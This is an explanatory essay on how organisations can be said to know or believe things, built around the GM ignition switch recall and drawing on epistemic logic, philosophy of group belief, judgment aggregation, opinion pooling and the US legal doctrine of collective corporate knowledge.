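# Distributed knowledge and shared belief in organisations that develop high-risk technology

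## What does it mean for an organisation to know or believe something?

Organisations that develop high-risk technology, such as car makers, oil companies, space agencies and AI developers, divide safety work among many people. One team tests components, another studies failures in the field, lawyers handle claims, and executives decide what to release. Each has some of the information about the danger. Yet people say that "the company knew" or "the agency believed the risk was low", as if the organisation had a mind of its own. Logicians, philosophers, courts and accident researchers have explained such statements in different ways. The question is whether an organisation as a whole can hold a single, definite belief about how its work will turn out.

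### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall several models of small car, mainly the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because the ignition switch turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "Run" to "Accessory" or "Off" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and cut power to the airbags, so they might not inflate in a crash. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths, but the news report *GM deal with investigators* (DW, 2015) gives 124.

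GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken a decade. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) drew on interviews with more than 230 witnesses. The following year, GM admitted to a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Together, the two documents make it possible to work out who knew what, and when.

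Some people knew from the start that the switch was weak. In March 2001 the engineer in charge of it set a minimum torque of 15 newton-centimetres, and over the following year the supplier's samples repeatedly fell short. In an email, the engineer complained of being "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch on sale in the Ion in 2002. By 2004 the problem was widely known. Customers complained, GM's own test drivers reported stalls, journalists' cars cut out, and in June 2005 two executives in charge of safety drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch it off.

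No later than 2001, some other GM employees understood that an ignition in Accessory or Off cuts the power to the module that fires the airbags, but the engineers who debated the switch in 2004 and 2005 did not. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014), which summarises the findings for a Senate subcommittee, calls this amazing. It is hard to disagree, because GM had a committee of engineers from across the vehicle's systems whose purpose was to notice when a fault in one part affected another. The committee saw proposed fixes for the switch in March 2005, a month after a notice to dealers had listed "Loss of Electrical Systems" among the effects. That summer the managers at the first stage of GM's recall process looked at the switch, judged that it posed no safety concern and sent it no further. None of them seems to have realised that the airbags were among the systems that lost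 power.

The first person on record to trace a crash to the combination of the two facts was a police officer in Wisconsin, not anyone at GM or its regulator. In February 2007 the officer wrote, in a report on a collision that had killed two teenagers in a Cobalt, that the ignition appeared to have been in Accessory and that this had kept the airbags from inflating. A team at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April and cited GM's own bulletin about the switch. GM had an electronic copy of the officer's report in its files that year, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), but its investigators apparently never read it. IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* reports that the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later admitted it had discounted explanations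 of this kind or failed to follow them up.

GM took five more years. In 2007 it assigned one engineer to track Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not deployed. By early 2011 its lawyers handling claims from those crashes knew that the ignition was somehow involved, and in July they arranged a meeting with the group that investigated defects. Nobody there yet suspected the switch's torque. In spring 2012 an engineer visiting a salvage yard noticed how little effort it took to turn the key of a 2006 Cobalt. The group bought fish scales at a bait and tackle shop and measured the force. One of the engineers then found the 2005 bulletin, and the next day told a superior that the slipping switch was probably the cause.

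Tim Murphy, who chaired the House of Representatives' inquiry, gave a later date. In the hearing record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), he says that GM linked the airbags to the ignition's position in 2009 and took another four years to trace the problem to the switch. His later date probably reflects a separate discovery. The switch's engineer had approved a stronger version in 2006 without changing the part number, and GM's investigators didn't understand why newer cars behaved differently until 2013, after an expert for a victim's family took switches apart and compared them. Spring 2012 is the better date for the link between the switch and the airbags, since GM has admitted to it in detail.

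Missing knowledge is also a convenient explanation for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) immediately dismissed the investigation as a whitewash. The Center, a consumer group, argued that a car that loses power on the road is dangerous whether or not its airbags work, a point on which GM had lost a federal case in 1976. GM's own admissions support much of this argument. During the first review, the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued that losing power steering and brakes was hazardous enough to justify a fix regardless of cost, but lost the argument. Another manager kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 service bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. The split between people who knew about the switch and people who knew about airbags explains why GM missed the airbag failures, but not why it treated a stall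 in a moving car as an annoyance, or why people who had the whole story kept it out of the normal recall process for twenty months after spring 2012.

### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, the computer scientists Halpern and Moses define precise terms for the ways a group can know something. They wrote the definitions for networks of processors, but the definitions can be applied to people with some care. The notation $K_A\,p$ means "A knows that p". On the usual definition, this holds when p is true in every situation consistent with A's information.

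A group G has mutual knowledge of p, written $E_G\,p$, when every member knows p, whether or not any of them knows that the others do. It has common knowledge of p, written $C_G\,p$, when everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.

$$C_G\,p = E_G\,p \wedge E_G E_G\,p \wedge E_G E_G E_G\,p \wedge \dots$$

Distributed knowledge, $D_G\,p$, is much weaker than either. It means that p follows from everything the members know put together, even if no member knows p. To test for it, one can check whether p is true in every possible situation that no member's information rules out.

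Suppose A knows p, and B knows that p implies q. There are four situations to consider.

| Situation | For A | For B | For both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | possible | possible | possible |
| p true, q false | possible | excluded | excluded |
| p false, q true | excluded | possible | excluded |
| p false, q false | excluded | possible | excluded |

Only the top row is compatible with A's and B's combined information, and q is true there, so $D_G\,q$ holds. But A's information alone allows a situation in which q is false, and so does B's, so neither of them knows q. One sentence from either would be enough for the other to know q.

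In the GM case, p is "the switch can slip out of Run on the road" and q is "the airbags can fail to deploy in a crash". Some engineers knew p before the switch went into production in 2002, and other employees knew by 2001 that p implies q. If those employees were still at GM, the company had distributed knowledge of the danger before it sold any cars with the switch, and about five years before the police officer in Wisconsin worked it out. GM eventually put the whole inference on one slide, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014): the keys may be turning a switch with too little torque, and the airbags will not deploy unless the ignition is in Run.

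Distributed knowledge is a weak form of knowledge. It covers whatever someone with all the members' information and unlimited time to reason could deduce, whether or not anyone ever does.

The definition also requires that whatever the members pool is true, as knowledge has to be. Beliefs can be false, so pooling them may produce a contradiction. In 2012 GM's investigators found weak switches in older cars and firm ones in newer cars. The part numbers were identical, and the switch's engineer, when asked, denied having made any relevant change. These beliefs contradict one another if we also make the natural assumption that identical parts behave alike. The striking-out procedure then rules out every situation, and every conclusion follows trivially. When members disagree about the facts, somebody has to decide whose beliefs to discount before "what they believe between them" means anything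 useful.

The difference between mutual and common knowledge matters most when people will act only if they can count on others to act too. A committee that hears a presentation together comes close to common knowledge of its contents, since everyone saw everyone else listening. An email to the same people would achieve less, since each might read it and wonder whether the others had. GM's recall reviewers in the summer of 2005 probably had something like common knowledge that the switch slipped, but this didn't help them, because nobody in the room knew the fact about the airbags.

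Halpern and Moses proved that sending more messages cannot create common knowledge if messages may get lost. In the standard illustration, two generals on opposite hills win only if they attack together, and the enemy may catch their only messenger. General A sends word to attack at dawn. If the message arrives, General B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows. B therefore sends a confirmation, but cannot tell whether it arrives. Each delivery adds one layer of "knows that the other knows", and common knowledge needs infinitely many. If common knowledge arose after ten deliveries, the sender of the tenth message could not tell whether it had arrived, and so would have to allow that only nine had. Common knowledge, by definition, holds in every situation that a member considers possible, so it would also have to exist after nine deliveries. By the same reasoning, it would have to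 exist before any message was delivered, which is impossible because B would not yet know the plan.

Halpern and Moses concluded that practical systems cannot, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge, though they can often attain weaker forms, such as everyone coming to know a fact within a fixed interval. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a definition that preserves familiar analyses in changing settings where common knowledge as traditionally defined never arises. An organisation that circulates a safety finding and collects read receipts can therefore get mutual knowledge and one or two further levels, such as everyone knowing that everyone knows the finding. Whether that is enough depends on how sure each reader needs to be that the others know it too.

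### What people mean by "the company believes"

By the spring of 2012 "GM knew" that its switch could disable airbags, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The statement of facts behind that announcement is more careful: "certain GM personnel knew". Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, justifies inferring that a company knows something from the fact that some of its personnel do. Even in ordinary speech, "the company believes" can refer to at least three different things.

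An organisation's belief or knowledge can refer to its official position, which is what it states or signs through its authorised procedures. GM took such a position in June 2005, when a senior manager and a company lawyer approved a press statement admitting that drivers could switch off the Cobalt's ignition by bumping it. In reply to a further question, GM told a newspaper that it did not believe this was a safety issue, and it let that assurance stand until the recall.

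It can also refer to the spread of opinion among the members. A belief that most or all members hold individually is a shared belief. In 2005 the engineers who decided about the switch came close to sharing the mistaken belief that it was not a safety matter. The Cobalt's performance manager thought it was, and most of GM's workforce presumably had no view.

The remaining sense concerns what the organisation assumes when it acts. Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for treating a claim as true for the purpose of acting, without necessarily believing it. From spring 2012 to spring 2013 GM dealers went on selling used cars with the defective switch, and GM certified that the ignition systems and keys of those cars had passed a safety check. Its sales operation was thus accepting that the switches were safe during months when its engineers were measuring how unsafe they were. In 2005 the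 company's official position, the prevailing opinion and its conduct had all been consistent. By the summer of 2012 the best-informed employees believed the opposite of what the company had said and of what it assumed in selling the cars.

An organisation's beliefs are hard to infer from its actions alone, because its actions also depend on what it wants. GM turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. If GM valued a life at an illustrative $5 million, refusing to spend the dollar would make sense only if it expected the change to save fewer than one life per 5 million cars. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths among somewhat more than 2 million recalled cars, or roughly one per 140,000. Valukas attributes the refusal to a mistaken belief, arguing that the engineers debated cost because they did not understand that they were looking at a safety defect. A harsher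 critic could attribute it to a correct belief and a lower value placed on life. Choosing between the two requires other evidence, and what GM's engineers wrote and did at the time supports Valukas's explanation in the case of the airbags, but much less clearly in the case of the stalls.

The calculation also depends on a probability. The operators K, E, C and D distinguish only between knowing and not knowing, whereas an engineer asked about a future accident will usually have a degree of confidence. Members of an organisation can therefore differ in how confident they are as well as in what they believe. GM's staff differed in confidence in the spring of 2012, when one engineer thought the slipping switch was the probable cause, the investigator in charge kept pressing for other explanations, and an executive wanted more scientific confirmation. Measurements on 22 May largely settled the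 question. The Cobalt's performance manager in 2005 and the engineer who later tracked the airbag crashes differed in what they believed, because they were worried about different events.

Averaging people's probabilities can conceal how much they disagree. In one firm of ten people, everybody might put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent. In another firm of ten, nine might put it at zero while the tenth is certain that it will happen. Averaging, the simplest form of opinion pooling (any rule that combines several people's probabilities into one), gives 10 per cent for both firms. Yet the first firm has a shared belief, while the second has a lone dissenter whom the other nine think mistaken. The two firms could still sign identical safety statements and both decide to go ahead.

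## Can an organisation hold one belief of its own?

A signed safety statement is not enough to establish what a firm believes. Philosophers have proposed other ways to determine this, mostly by thinking about small groups such as committees, juries and boards. They disagree most about how far a group's belief can differ from its members' beliefs.

### What most members believe

According to the summative view, which is the simplest account, a group believes p if and only if all or most of its members believe p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes this view to Anthony Quinton, who argued in 1975 that talk about a group's mental states is indirect talk about its members' mental states. On this view, an organisation's belief is just a shared belief, and a good anonymous survey could reveal it.

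The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has long argued that a group can believe something its members do not personally believe. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman imagine Joe remarking to Karen that it is a lovely day. Karen says yes to be agreeable. When Fred complains about the weather, Karen tells him that "we" think it's a lovely day, and this seems correct whatever she and Joe privately think. Members can also agree on something that their group does not believe. LSE's *Who Knows?* describes a jury whose members each have enough evidence to know that the defendant is guilty, but the jury as a body does not, because of the standards it has to follow.

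*Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, describes a philosophy department that agrees after hours of discussion that Jane Smith is the best-qualified applicant left for its graduate programme. No one in the department believes this, but they all think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department still calls her the best, defends the choice to administrators and works hard to recruit her. A defender of the summative view can reply that the members do share a belief, that Smith is the applicant to put forward, and that this explains everything they do. The philosopher Aguisoul goes further, arguing that in such cases, which usually involve structured groups such as committees and governments, the group's belief is still the belief of the majority.

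Large companies raise a more basic difficulty for the simple summative view. Most of GM's employees presumably had no opinion about the Cobalt's ignition switch, so on this view GM had no belief about it in either 2005 or 2012. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say which employees' beliefs count as the company's.

### Joint commitment and operative members

According to Gilbert, a group believes that p when its members have jointly committed themselves to believing p "as a body". Someone who decides alone to go to the store can change his mind without asking anyone, but a joint commitment forms when each person openly expresses readiness to commit them all, and normally nobody can then withdraw without the others' agreement. The members owe it to one another to speak and act together, in the relevant settings, as a single believer would. They can still add "personally, I doubt it", and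 none of them has to believe p. Some may have agreed only to end the meeting or to please somebody powerful.

Unlike the summative view, the account explains why people feel entitled to rebuke a colleague who contradicts the agreed view. Someone who voices doubts about a product's safety breaks an obligation to their colleagues if the office has agreed that the product is safe, but not if everyone just happens to think so. GM's performance manager for the Cobalt could have agreed to the 2005 decision in this sense while still thinking that a stalled car was dangerous.

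Thousands of employees who never meet cannot openly express readiness to one another. Gilbert's answer is "authorising" commitments, in which members agree to stand by whatever a leader announces, sometimes without knowing what it is. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela bases his account on the division of roles: certain operative members, acting in their official positions, jointly accept a view for the group, and everyone else ought to go along with it. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer, 2022) gives the example of Apple, where a few people at the top, but not the workers in a local store, have a say in what the company believes.

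Tuomela's account is realistic about authority, but the people with authority may lack the relevant facts. GM's recall reviewers in 2005 could commit the company, but the employees who understood the airbags had no part in the decision. Tuomela can reply that his account is meant to identify the views that bind a group, not the best-informed ones. He also recognises a second, merely factual kind of group belief, which concerns only how personal beliefs are distributed among the members. On this view, an organisation can have a binding belief that a switch is harmless and, in the looser factual sense, several other beliefs about it.

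### Do groups believe, or only accept?

Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that the group views Gilbert describes are a kind of acceptance, because groups adopt them as a means to their goals. If we call them beliefs, groups will often appear to change their beliefs for irrelevant reasons and so to behave irrationally. Gilbert calls philosophers who take this line "rejectionists". They usually define belief as involuntary and aimed at truth. It responds to evidence, has to fit with the believer's other beliefs, stays the same from one setting to another and comes in degrees. They define acceptance as voluntary and aimed at usefulness, so a person may accept a claim in one setting and drop it in the next. For example, a defence lawyer may believe that a client is guilty but not accept this when making the closing argument.

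Gilbert and Pilchman reply that a group's belief need not be acceptance. If acceptance is voluntary, whoever accepts a claim must have willed the acceptance. They imagine six strangers in a train compartment. One says that it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. On Gilbert's account, the six now collectively believe that it is stuffy, and the agreement also made them a group. Since no group existed beforehand to will the belief, it cannot be acceptance.

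Raul Hakli objects that a group can nonetheless form a view at will. Suppose a couple, Fran and Trudy, decide they need to believe their future is bright. Gilbert points out that the decision does not yet give them the belief. One of them still has to say that the future is bright and the other has to agree, and the conversation might end before they do. Hakli answers that this further step requires nothing special. Gilbert and Pilchman leave the point open and question the terms of the debate instead. They argue that philosophers defined belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, so there is no reason to expect groups to fit either definition neatly.

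The train example shows only that some joint commitments do not come from a group's decision. A car company's position on a defect usually does. The people who approved GM's press statement of June 2005 presumably had its consequences in mind. Wray's description fits official positions of this kind better than Gilbert's does, whatever we call them. One response, in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, revises Gilbert's account so that the members commit themselves to p as true, rather than to doing something as a body. That makes the commitment look more like a belief, but people can still enter into it for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

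### Telling a belief from a lie

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses this freedom to choose to object to every account based on joint acceptance. Her main example is a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All of its directors know and believe the research linking smoking to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they publish this in their advertising.

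Lying requires stating something one believes to be false. If joint acceptance is enough for group belief, then the company believed that smoking is harmless once its directors agreed to accept that claim, and its advertisements were sincere. Any board could then keep its company from lying by passing a resolution to accept a claim before the company made it.

Schwengerer accepts that Philip Morris does not lie in this example and argues that its fault lies in how it handles evidence. If the company as a whole has the research as evidence, then it has failed to bring its belief into line with that evidence. If only the individual directors have the research, because the board has also agreed to treat the studies as unreliable, then the company lacks evidence that it ought to have. Either failure would explain why we blame it. This defence is consistent but hard to accept, because the directors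 were not mistaken about smoking and wanted to mislead other people about it. Calling this an epistemic failing leaves out the deception, which is the main wrong.

Under Lackey's alternative, the Group Agent Account, a group believes that p when a significant percentage of its operative members believe that p and their grounds are not "substantively incoherent" when put together. Philip Morris meets both conditions for the belief that smoking is harmful, so it lies when it denies this. By this test, GM probably did not lie when it said in June 2005 that the switch was not a safety issue, since most of the engineers who decided about the switch seem to have believed that.

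Dunn's *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's 2021 book of the same name, illustrates the second condition with a university department that unanimously favours one job candidate. Half the members think the candidate is the best teacher and researcher, while the other half want to destroy the department and think the candidate is the worst. Strong new evidence of the candidate's ability would support one half's reasons and ruin the other's, so we could not say whether it supported "the department's belief". Lackey concludes that the department has no such belief.

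Dunn objects that the same puzzle arises for groups whose reasons are compatible. Some national security advisers think a country is stable because its economy is doing well, and others think so because its politics are calm. If the economy then weakens, it is again unclear what happens to the group's belief. Lackey could say that these advisers have no group belief either, but then hardly any group would have one. The objection matters for safety work because an engineer, a lawyer and a statistician who all consider a product safe will usually have different reasons. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) also objects that a scientific community may teach a theory, fund it and hire people to work on it even when its members favour the theory for contradictory reasons. The natural explanation is that the community believes the theory.

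People who hide their opinions cause a different problem. Suppose every manager on a release committee privately thinks a product is dangerous but speaks in favour of release because they think the other managers consider it safe. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If the managers' private reasons are compatible, then on Lackey's account the committee believes that the product is dangerous. But that belief plays no part in anything the committee discusses or decides, and Lackey holds that a group's beliefs must be able to figure in its deliberations. Counting only openly expressed beliefs would again let members express whatever suited them. Lackey can reply that individuals also fail to recognise some of their own beliefs. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) finds that her view makes groups especially prone to this lack of self-knowledge, and that it may give them a new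 way to escape the charge of lying. What members say in meetings is more useful for predicting what the committee will do than what they privately believe.

### Three teams judge a release

So far the members have had opinions about a single claim, but in safety work the claim that matters usually depends on several others. Suppose an organisation considers a release unsafe if and only if a hazard is real and the safeguard against it would fail. Three teams give their judgements.

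| | Is the hazard real? | Would the safeguard fail? | Is the release unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Team 2 | yes | no | no |
| Team 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each team's views are consistent, yet most teams accept that the hazard is real, most accept that the safeguard would fail, and most deny that the release is unsafe. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern, now called the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges.

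*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that each condition for a decision can have majority support in a group even though every member votes against the decision. In its example, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers vote against the guard.

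Majority voting is not to blame, because List and Pettit prove that the problem affects a whole class of procedures. They consider any rule that takes the judgements of two or more people and produces one set of judgements for the group. The claims in question include at least two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. We would like the group's judgements to meet the standards that they assume each member already meets. These are completeness (for every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation), consistency (it never accepts both) and deductive closure (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). There are also three conditions on the rule itself:

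- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements that members who meet those standards could hold.
- Anonymity: swapping members' judgements around makes no difference, so nobody's opinion has extra weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and depends on it in the same way for all claims.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always produces complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.

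The three teams show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the organisation accepts a claim can depend only on how many teams accept it. Let P be "the hazard is real" and Q be "the safeguard would fail". Two of the three teams accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q", so the organisation must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts the third claim. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", and the organisation has rejected P. The argument does not depend on majority voting, so changing the number of votes needed to pass a claim will not help.

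For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add pairs of people with opposite opinions, so the three claims still have equal support. For groups with an even number, they split support equally between "P and Q" and its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

Every solution gives up one of the requirements. A group can give up universal domain and rely on discussion to bring opinions closer together. This works if the members can stand in a line so that, on each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The three teams cannot do this because Team 1 shares one premise with each of the others and so has to stand in the middle, but it is the only team that accepts the conclusion, which puts teams that reject it on both sides. A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide,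 which List and Pettit think is roughly what many companies do with their directors. It can also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority. With three claims, their formula requires more than two thirds, which here means all three teams, so the organisation would have no view on any of the claims, including the one about the hazard.

The remaining practical option is to give up systematicity and give some claims priority over others. If the organisation decides by premises, it votes on the hazard and the safeguard and accepts whatever follows, so it judges the release unsafe although two of its three teams disagree. If it decides by conclusion, it votes only on whether the release is unsafe and goes ahead with it, but has no agreed reason for thinking the release safe.

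Suppose each team has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of the two questions correctly, and all the answers are independent. If the release is unsafe, the organisation detects this about 80 per cent of the time when it decides by premises and about 70 per cent when it decides by conclusion. If only one of the two premises is true, so that the release is safe, it raises a false alarm about 9 per cent of the time when it decides by premises and about 7 per cent when it decides by conclusion. An organisation that fears disasters more than delays would do better to decide by premises. It would also have a record of which premise to re-examine when new evidence comes in.

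However, it is optimistic to assume that the teams are independent and equally good at both questions. If team 2 has spent a year on the hazard and team 3 has spent a year on the safeguard, it makes sense to trust each on its own subject. The organisation then concludes that the release is unsafe, although neither of these teams believes this. If each team knows its subject, the organisation has used its distributed knowledge to reach that conclusion.

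One weakness of deciding by premises, which List and Pettit point out themselves, is that people can disagree about which claims are the premises. For example, an engineer who has seen a product run for years without an accident may start from "it is safe" and infer that the safeguard must work.

### Groups as agents

List and Pettit argue that a group that pursues aims over time has to reconcile each new judgement with the ones already on record, even if this means overruling a majority of its members. Their example is a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to reduce other spending, its earlier announcements limit what it can say. They went on to argue that a group organised to do this is an agent in its own right, with beliefs that depend on its members' attitudes but may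 match none of them.

Lackey objects that a group that decides what it believes by majority vote on each premise could too easily avoid lying. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* recounts her example of a tobacco company with three directors. Smoking is safe if and only if it does not cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each director thinks it causes a different one of these diseases and not the other two, so for each disease, a majority thinks smoking does not cause it. All three directors think smoking is dangerous, but the company believes it is safe and can sincerely say so. Lackey adds that a group could keep changing its procedure until it got the belief it wanted.

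Dunn replies that a charter might fix the decision procedure in advance. The company would then have no more control over its beliefs than its directors have over theirs. This seems right, and outsiders can check whether an organisation chose its procedure before or after it knew what answer the procedure would give. But it is still odd for a company to sincerely report that smoking is safe when everyone in charge thinks otherwise.

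### Combining probabilities

Voting also ignores how confident each member is. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* replaces the tobacco directors with a public health committee whose members believe a claim only if they are more than 95 per cent sure of it. Each member is 99 per cent sure that smoking does not cause two of the diseases and 93 per cent sure about the third, which is again a different disease for each member. No member can be more than 93 per cent sure that smoking is safe overall, so no member believes it. The committee's average confidence on each disease is 97 per cent. If it treats the three risks as independent, its confidence that smoking is safe is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91 per cent, which is below the 95 per cent threshold. If the committee instead counted votes on the premises, it would still believe that smoking is safe.

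The two best-known rules for opinion pooling work on the probabilities directly. Write $P_i$ for member i's probabilities and $w_i$ for the weight given to that member, where the weights add up to 1. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities for an event A:

$$P(A) = \sum_i w_i P_i(A)$$

Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead. It starts from a list of possible situations, $\omega$, exactly one of which is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

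$$P(\omega) = \frac{\prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i}}{\sum_{\omega'} \prod_i P_i(\omega')^{w_i}}$$

Suppose two teams both think that the hazard and the failure of the safeguard are independent, but disagree about which is more likely. The table gives each team equal weight.

| | Hazard real | Safeguard fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Team B | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 50% | 16% |
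| Geometric pool | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Pooling the teams' probabilities produces the discursive dilemma again in numerical form. The teams agree that there is a 16 per cent chance of both things happening and that the two are independent. The linear pool preserves the 16 per cent but not the independence, which would require 25 per cent. The geometric pool, applied to the four combinations of hazard and safeguard, preserves the independence but not the 16 per cent.

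Linear pooling also gives the same answer however finely we divide up the possibilities, while the geometric answer can depend on how we divide them. If the list contained only "both" and "not both", the geometric answer would be 16 per cent too.

Geometric pooling has an advantage over linear pooling when teams agree on how strong new evidence is: it gives the same result whether they pool their estimates before or after updating. Suppose one team puts the chance of a defect at 10 per cent and another at 50 per cent, and both consider a new test result nine times as likely if the defect exists as if it doesn't. Updating by Bayes' rule takes them to 50 and 90 per cent. The geometric pool is 75 per cent in either order, while the linear pool is 70 per cent if the teams update first and about 79 per cent if they pool first.

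Linear and geometric pooling treat a lone dissenter very differently. In the firm of ten, where nine people rule out a disaster and the tenth is certain of it, the geometric pool is undefined because someone has ruled out each outcome. If the nine instead put the probability at 0.1 per cent and the dissenter puts it at 99 per cent, the linear pool is about 10 per cent and the geometric pool is about 0.3 per cent. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal when estimates differ as much as NASA's did for the space shuttle.

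GM needed to put the facts about the switch and the airbags together, and neither rule can do that. If one employee had known the fact about the switch, another had known the fact about the airbags, and both had put the chance of an airbag failure at 1 per cent, both rules would have returned 1 per cent. Pooling combines people's conclusions, so they have to exchange the facts some other way.

### Knowledge that nobody has in mind

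An organisation might store the facts rather than exchange them. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird draws on sociology and research on distributed cognition to ask when a group can know something as a group. In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Povich presents Lackey's reconstruction of Bird's conditions. A group knows that p if p is true and the relevant members can access the information that p. The group must also produce statements of some kind, have mechanisms that make those statements likely to be true, and use the statements in its actions or further thinking.

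Bird compares two scientists. Dr Q makes a discovery, tells nobody and dies, so the scientific community never knows it. Dr N publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, and everybody forgets it. According to Bird, no living person knows what Dr N found, but the community still does, because any scientist could look it up.

Lackey objects that knowing something should make it reasonable to act on it. If the community approved a drug whose safety depended on Dr N's forgotten result, it would have been lucky. She also argues that if most scientists had come to believe the opposite, their belief would undermine whatever the community supposedly knew. In her view, the community is only in a position to know the result.

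Povich replies that people can also act in line with something they know without acting on it, and that doing so is just as unreasonable for them. To act on Dr N's result, the community would have to use the publication. He imagines an automated system that checks old papers for statistical quality and passes the good ones to another system, which recommends drugs for approval. An official could then approve a drug because of Dr N's result without having heard of it. Povich also argues that the community can reliably correct the scientists who believe the opposite by consulting its own literature.

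The reply works for organisations that really have such a system. GM's investigators could presumably have found the Wisconsin police officer's report in the company's files, but GM had no process that reliably checked such reports and passed their conclusions to the people who decided on recalls. Because GM lacked most of what Bird requires, "in a position to know" describes it better than "knew".

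### What scattered safety knowledge would need

Each account requires more than distributed knowledge for GM itself to believe, or on Bird's account to know, that its switch could disable the airbags.

| Account | What has to happen | GM, the switch and the airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Summative view | Most members believe the conclusion | Probably never before the recall |
| Joint commitment | Members openly commit themselves to the conclusion, or authorise someone to do it for them | In 2005 GM's public position was the opposite |
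| Operative members | People with the authority to decide accept the conclusion in their official roles | Apparently not until GM decided on the recall |
| Deciding by premises | A body with authority judges each fact and accepts what follows | The 2005 reviewers judged the switch without the fact about the airbags |
| Social knowing | Members can get at a true finding that has passed a reliable check and feeds into decisions | The police report was on file from 2007, but nobody used it |
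| Lackey's account | A significant percentage of operative members believe the conclusion on compatible grounds | Spring 2012, if GM's defect investigators count as operative |

Deciding by premises and social knowing come closest to treating distributed knowledge as enough for an organisation to hold a belief, because both allow it to reach a conclusion that no single member believes. Both still need a working procedure that brings the facts together.

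The accounts also disagree about GM's certification of used cars with the defective switch after spring 2012. If the defect investigators were operative members, on Lackey's account GM was certifying something it believed to be false, even if the staff who issued the certificates were sincere. If only the executives who could order a recall were operative members, GM may not have believed it was false. Philosophers usually leave the question of who the operative members are to be settled case by case, and most of the disagreement here is about that question.

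## When do courts treat scattered knowledge as the company's own?

Many offences require the defendant to have known or intended something, so when the defendant is a company, the judge has to tell the jury whose knowledge or intent counts as the company's. American courts usually accept any employee's. Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company commits a crime if an employee commits it while doing the company's work and at least partly for its benefit. The rule doesn't help a prosecutor when the incriminating knowledge is spread over several people, none of whom knew enough to be guilty.

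### Adding up what the tellers knew

The federal appeals decision *United States v. Bank of New England* (First Circuit, 1987) is the standard authority for adding together what a company's employees separately know. Between May 1983 and July 1984 a customer, James McDonough, made 31 cash withdrawals from one branch of the bank. Each time he gave a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount within 15 days, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. The bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena.

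The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew about its duty to report if a single employee knew about it. If instead one employee knew one part of the requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, then "the bank knows them all". The judge said the bank had acted wilfully if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference", which the jury could judge from how it trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts and acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

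On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction let a jury convict it for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among employees and could otherwise argue that no single employee understood the whole. This collective knowledge doctrine is very close to what logicians call distributed knowledge, with the jurors drawing the conclusion from the combined facts.

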